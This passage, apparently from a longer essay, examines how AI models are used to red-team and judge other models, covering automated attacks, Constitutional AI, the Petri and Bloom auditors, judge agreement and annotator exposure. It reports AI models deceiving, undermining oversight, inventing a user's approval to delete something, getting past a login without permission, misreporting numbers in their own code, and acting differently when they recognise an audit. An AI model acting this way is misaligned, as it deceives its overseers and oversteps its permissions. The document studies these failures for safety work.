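None of this evidence measures how much accuracy an annotator loses through distress or numbness. Developers could check by repeating a few items at the start and end of a shift, and again several weeks later. If severity ratings for the same text fell over time, shorter shifts might produce better labels, which would offset part of the expense. The repeated items wouldn't have to be the most disturbing ones, so the check would add little exposure to harmful material.

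## Can AI systems do the provoking and the judging?

People still see harmful material when the text is softened, shifts are shorter and warnings are given. Developers can also use AI systems for the work. One model can search for inputs that make another misbehave, and a model can judge the results against written principles. Both methods date from 2022 and are now routine, but people still do part of the work.

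### Models that provoke other models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for offensive replies from a chatbot without asking people to write the questions. One language model wrote 500,000 opening questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 1,400 hours to read them all but only 51 to read the flagged ones.

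The same approach uncovered other harms. The chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own, repeated private information from its training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others.

The classifier still depended on human work, because it had been trained on paid red-teamers' conversations with chatbots. Automation let the researchers apply that training to half a million new answers.

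### Written principles instead of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of human annotators to choose the less harmful of two answers. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then train the reward model on these choices.

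The method removed human labels for harm, but not human contact with harmful material.

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Choices of the less harmful answer | 0 | 182,831 |
| Choices of the more helpful answer | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | 18,409 | 0 |

The human prompts came from red-teaming by crowdworkers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described this work in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 of the attacks.

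Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. Part of that advantage probably came from a change in the instructions. The people who supplied the harm labels had often rewarded evasive answers, whereas those who tested the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

The automated labels also had faults. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the labelling model reasoned step by step, its probabilities for every choice were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

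Sixteen principles are easier to inspect than thousands of private judgements, but each one determined about 11,400 labels, so a badly worded principle can do more damage than a careless annotator. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should develop such principles in future. They also warn that automation may make decisions harder to see.

### AI auditors

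Newer tools simulate whole situations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri. A researcher describes a scenario, which takes minutes of hands-on work. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tool calls, and talks to the model under test over many turns. A judge model scores the transcript. In Petri's first trial, on 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

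Because the tools are imaginary, the audit works like a hypothetical query, except that a model usually gives the judgement.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an expanded version of Petri with 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each scenario once, and three judge models scored every transcript, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model tested. The AI Security Institute has also used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

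A companion tool measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. Devising and generating the tests took a few days. They produced 19,200 transcripts, which would take a person 3,200 hours to read at ten minutes each.

By September 2026, these audits had grown further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports about 4,100 audit sessions for each model it compared. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic still uses crowdworkers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

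Even thousands of sessions can miss a rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have a 66% chance of missing it. Anthropic considers this an inherent limit of behavioural testing. By monitoring real use inside the company, it did find behaviours that rare, such as a model inventing a user's approval to delete something.

A clean result is also less reassuring if the model recognised the audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 that this recognition had shaped a choice.

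### Do people or programs find more?

Programs find more failures than people do, but many of those failures can be the same. Perez and colleagues trained one version of their question-writing model to get as many offensive replies as possible. It succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Another version, penalized more heavily for drifting from its original style, wrote questions about as varied and effective as those of the paid human adversaries.

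People and models also found different problems. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the untrained model's questions and up to 19% of the trained models'. The human questions were more of a test of what happens when a user is abusive, while the models' questions more often showed that a polite user could get an offensive answer. Perez and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other. They classified answers only as offensive or not, so their figures don't show which approach found the more severely offensive answers.

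A later comparison seems to show a clearer advantage for programs. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses people's attempts at a set of red-teaming challenges.

| Approach | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Manual | 47.6% |
| Part manual, part automated | 63.1% |
| Fully automated | 76.9% |

But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. Some may also have turned to manual work only when a program failed, which would leave the mixed group with harder challenges. So the figures don't show how much automation would help a typical user. They also come from tasks with a definite solution, whereas someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

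*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human attackers with programs. Open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human attempt understates what a skilled person can do. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, and each attempt costs much less.

In an invented example, a red-teamer makes 50 attempts in a day and a program makes 100,000.

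| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 10% | 1% |
| Different weaknesses found | 5 | 20 |
| Weaknesses the other missed | 2 | 17 |

The person has the higher success rate and the program does better on every other measure, but a developer who used only the program would miss two weaknesses. If one of those two could get somebody killed and the program's 17 all led only to mild insults, the person's day of work would have been more valuable. A useful comparison would therefore report the number and severity of distinct weaknesses, along with the hours and money spent.

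### How closely AI judges agree with people

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers. On 221 fairly easy pairs, the best models were right well over 90% of the time. After the researchers added 217 harder pairs, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

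In a more recent check, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly a behaviour was present, then had 11 models score them too. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined their instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both models' scores.

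As with simulated robots, a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error. A judge that scored every transcript three points too low would miss most of the serious cases, because Bloom counts a behaviour as present only at 7 out of 10 or above. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most closely on low and high scores. The few large disagreements had no common cause, though some involved technical jargon or borderline behaviour.

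Whether 0.75 or 0.86 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. Suppose each person's score is a shared judgement plus some personal variation. If two people's scores correlate at 0.64, a judge that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with either person at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, so 0.75 would be nearly as good as possible. If two people's scores correlated at 0.95, the ceiling would be about 0.97, and 0.75 would be well below it.

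Human agreement varies with the subject. The two people who labelled driving clips for DROPJ disagreed on only about 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip. Harm in pictures is less clear-cut. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees. The score was 0.568 when people rated how harmful an image was to themselves and 0.658 when they rated how harmful others would find it. The paper describes the ratings of harm to oneself as more consistent, even though their agreement score is lower. These scores use a different measure from Bloom's, so they can't be used to tell whether Opus 4.1 agrees with people better than people agree with each other. To find that out, researchers would need several people and the AI judge to score the same items.

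### What a bare label loses

Wang and colleagues also invited the 637 annotators to explain their ratings of 1,000 images, and received 5,372 comments. Many didn't fit the form's categories, which were bias, sexual content and violence.

Some people objected to the prompt rather than the image. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Others were disturbed by badly drawn faces, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Red paint frightened someone who thought most viewers would take it for blood. If all these people tick "harmful", a model trained on their labels can't distinguish a cruel prompt from a badly drawn face.

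The word "harmful" also leaves open who might be harmed. Every demographic group thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves, but the gap was smaller among Black annotators (0.14 on a five-point scale) than among white ones (0.34). When one prompt contained a racial slur, all the Black annotators labelled the resulting image safe and everyone else labelled it unsafe. A majority vote would record only "unsafe", and an AI judge trained on such votes would repeat the majority's view without indicating that anyone had disagreed.

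The comments show that people can give the same label for incompatible reasons. But they accompany only about 17% of the ratings, and a third of the annotators wrote none, so they don't measure how common each reason was.

AI systems may struggle to recover those reasons. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify moral concerns in the comments. When they first tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that people had already labelled, it found 42% of the posts about care for others and only 20% of those about purity, a moral concern linked to disgust. In the image study, annotators who expressed either concern tended to rate images as more harmful, so GPT-4o was missing many of the concerns associated with high harm ratings. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to test them on both reasons and labels.

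### Mistakes that the judge and the judged share

An AI judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. Perez and colleagues used versions of the same model, Gopher, as the question writer, the chatbot and the classifier in their experiment. If Gopher had learned to treat a prejudice as normal, the question writer might not have asked about it and the classifier might not have flagged it. The researchers acknowledge that bias could limit both the question writer and the classifier.

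Adding another judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses a share $m$ of harmful items, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

Suppose two AI judges each miss 10% of unsafe behaviour. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, it is the full 10%, so the second judge adds nothing. Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should make shared mistakes less likely, but models from different companies can still learn the same bias from similar text.

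An AI judge may also favour itself. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models decisions in which one option was connected to the model making the choice, and measured how often the model preferred that option. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more room to reason, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Declining is sensible, but someone else then has to make the judgement.

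An AI judge can also miss problems when it is less capable than the model it checks. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through manual review that some practice tasks rewarded the model for destructive actions, such as getting past a login screen for which it had no password. A wider audit then found that about half of the training environments for operating a computer either encouraged cheating or made it possible. The company had tested these environments with older models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests. It has since found that weaker models catch more of these flaws when given much more computing time.

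### What remains for people after filtering

Automation can reduce the total amount of harmful material that people see while making each person's work worse. Suppose a company has 10,000 items to label, of which 200 are severe. A model labels 9,000 by itself and passes the other 1,000 to people, including 150 of the severe ones. The last row assumes that a person reads 100 items in a shift.

| | Without the model | With the model |
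|---|---|---|
| Items people read | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe items people read | 200 | 150 |
| Severe share of what they read | 2% | 15% |
| Severe items no person sees | 0 | 50 |
| Severe items per shift | 2 | 15 |

Total exposure to severe material falls by a quarter. But if the company keeps only a tenth of its staff, each remaining worker sees 7.5 times as many severe items per shift. If it keeps everyone and gives each person ten items per shift, with harmless work for the rest of the day, each worker sees 1.5 severe items per shift instead of 2. An individual worker's exposure therefore depends mostly on the staffing decision.

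A better filter would help, but not enough to make up for such large staff cuts. If the model handled 150 of the severe items and sent only 50 to workers, total exposure would fall by three-quarters, but each remaining worker would see five severe items per shift instead of two.

If the model correctly labelled all 50 of the unseen severe items as severe, it spared people from reading them. But if it labelled them harmless, the next model would learn from them that such material is acceptable. Perez and colleagues suggest flagging items at a lower level of suspicion to catch more of these errors, though people would then have more false alarms to read.

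Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, worry that automation will make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from the wellbeing of those who still do it. They also doubt that companies can ever fully automate judgements about contested and changing subjects. Their essay does not test these claims, but the example shows how the remaining workers could lose support. A manager who tracks only the total would see a 25% improvement and might cut counselling or rotation just as those workers needed them more.

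### Who checks the automated judge?

People often check only a small share of the material that models judge. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, or about three per behaviour. That is enough to reveal that a judge fails badly overall, but not that it fails on a particular behaviour.

Developers also use models to review their safety assessments. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the alignment assessment of the newer model. The review found no material misrepresentation, but it did find that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps Anthropic already knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. The criticism was useful, but the reviewer was another model from the same developer and might share some of the blind spots.

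Outside review has mostly been more limited. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the documentation was, without testing the models. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. But a developer that runs Petri on its own model can still choose the scenarios and which results to publish.

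People can also overrule an automated judge that is right. In November 2026, an automated grader flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming the flagged cases and at first taking them for false alarms, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Peralice calls the findings tentative, but the episode shows that a quick human check can be worse than none if the checker relies on the model's account of what it did.

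The filtering example shows roughly how much checking is needed. If the model wrongly labelled all 50 of the unseen severe items as harmless, those mistakes would make up about 0.56% of the 9,000 items it settled. Someone who checked 100 of those items at random would have a 57% chance of finding no mistakes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check about 540. Those would include about three severe items on average, so the check would add little exposure.

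However, it would add a lot of work, since people would read 1,540 items instead of 1,000. Checking only the items the judge was least sure about would take less work, but it would miss the mistakes the judge made with confidence. A single check also becomes outdated. The training environments that Anthropic hadn't rechecked are a reason to repeat the check whenever the judge, the model being judged or the kind of material changes, and to keep taking small random samples in between.
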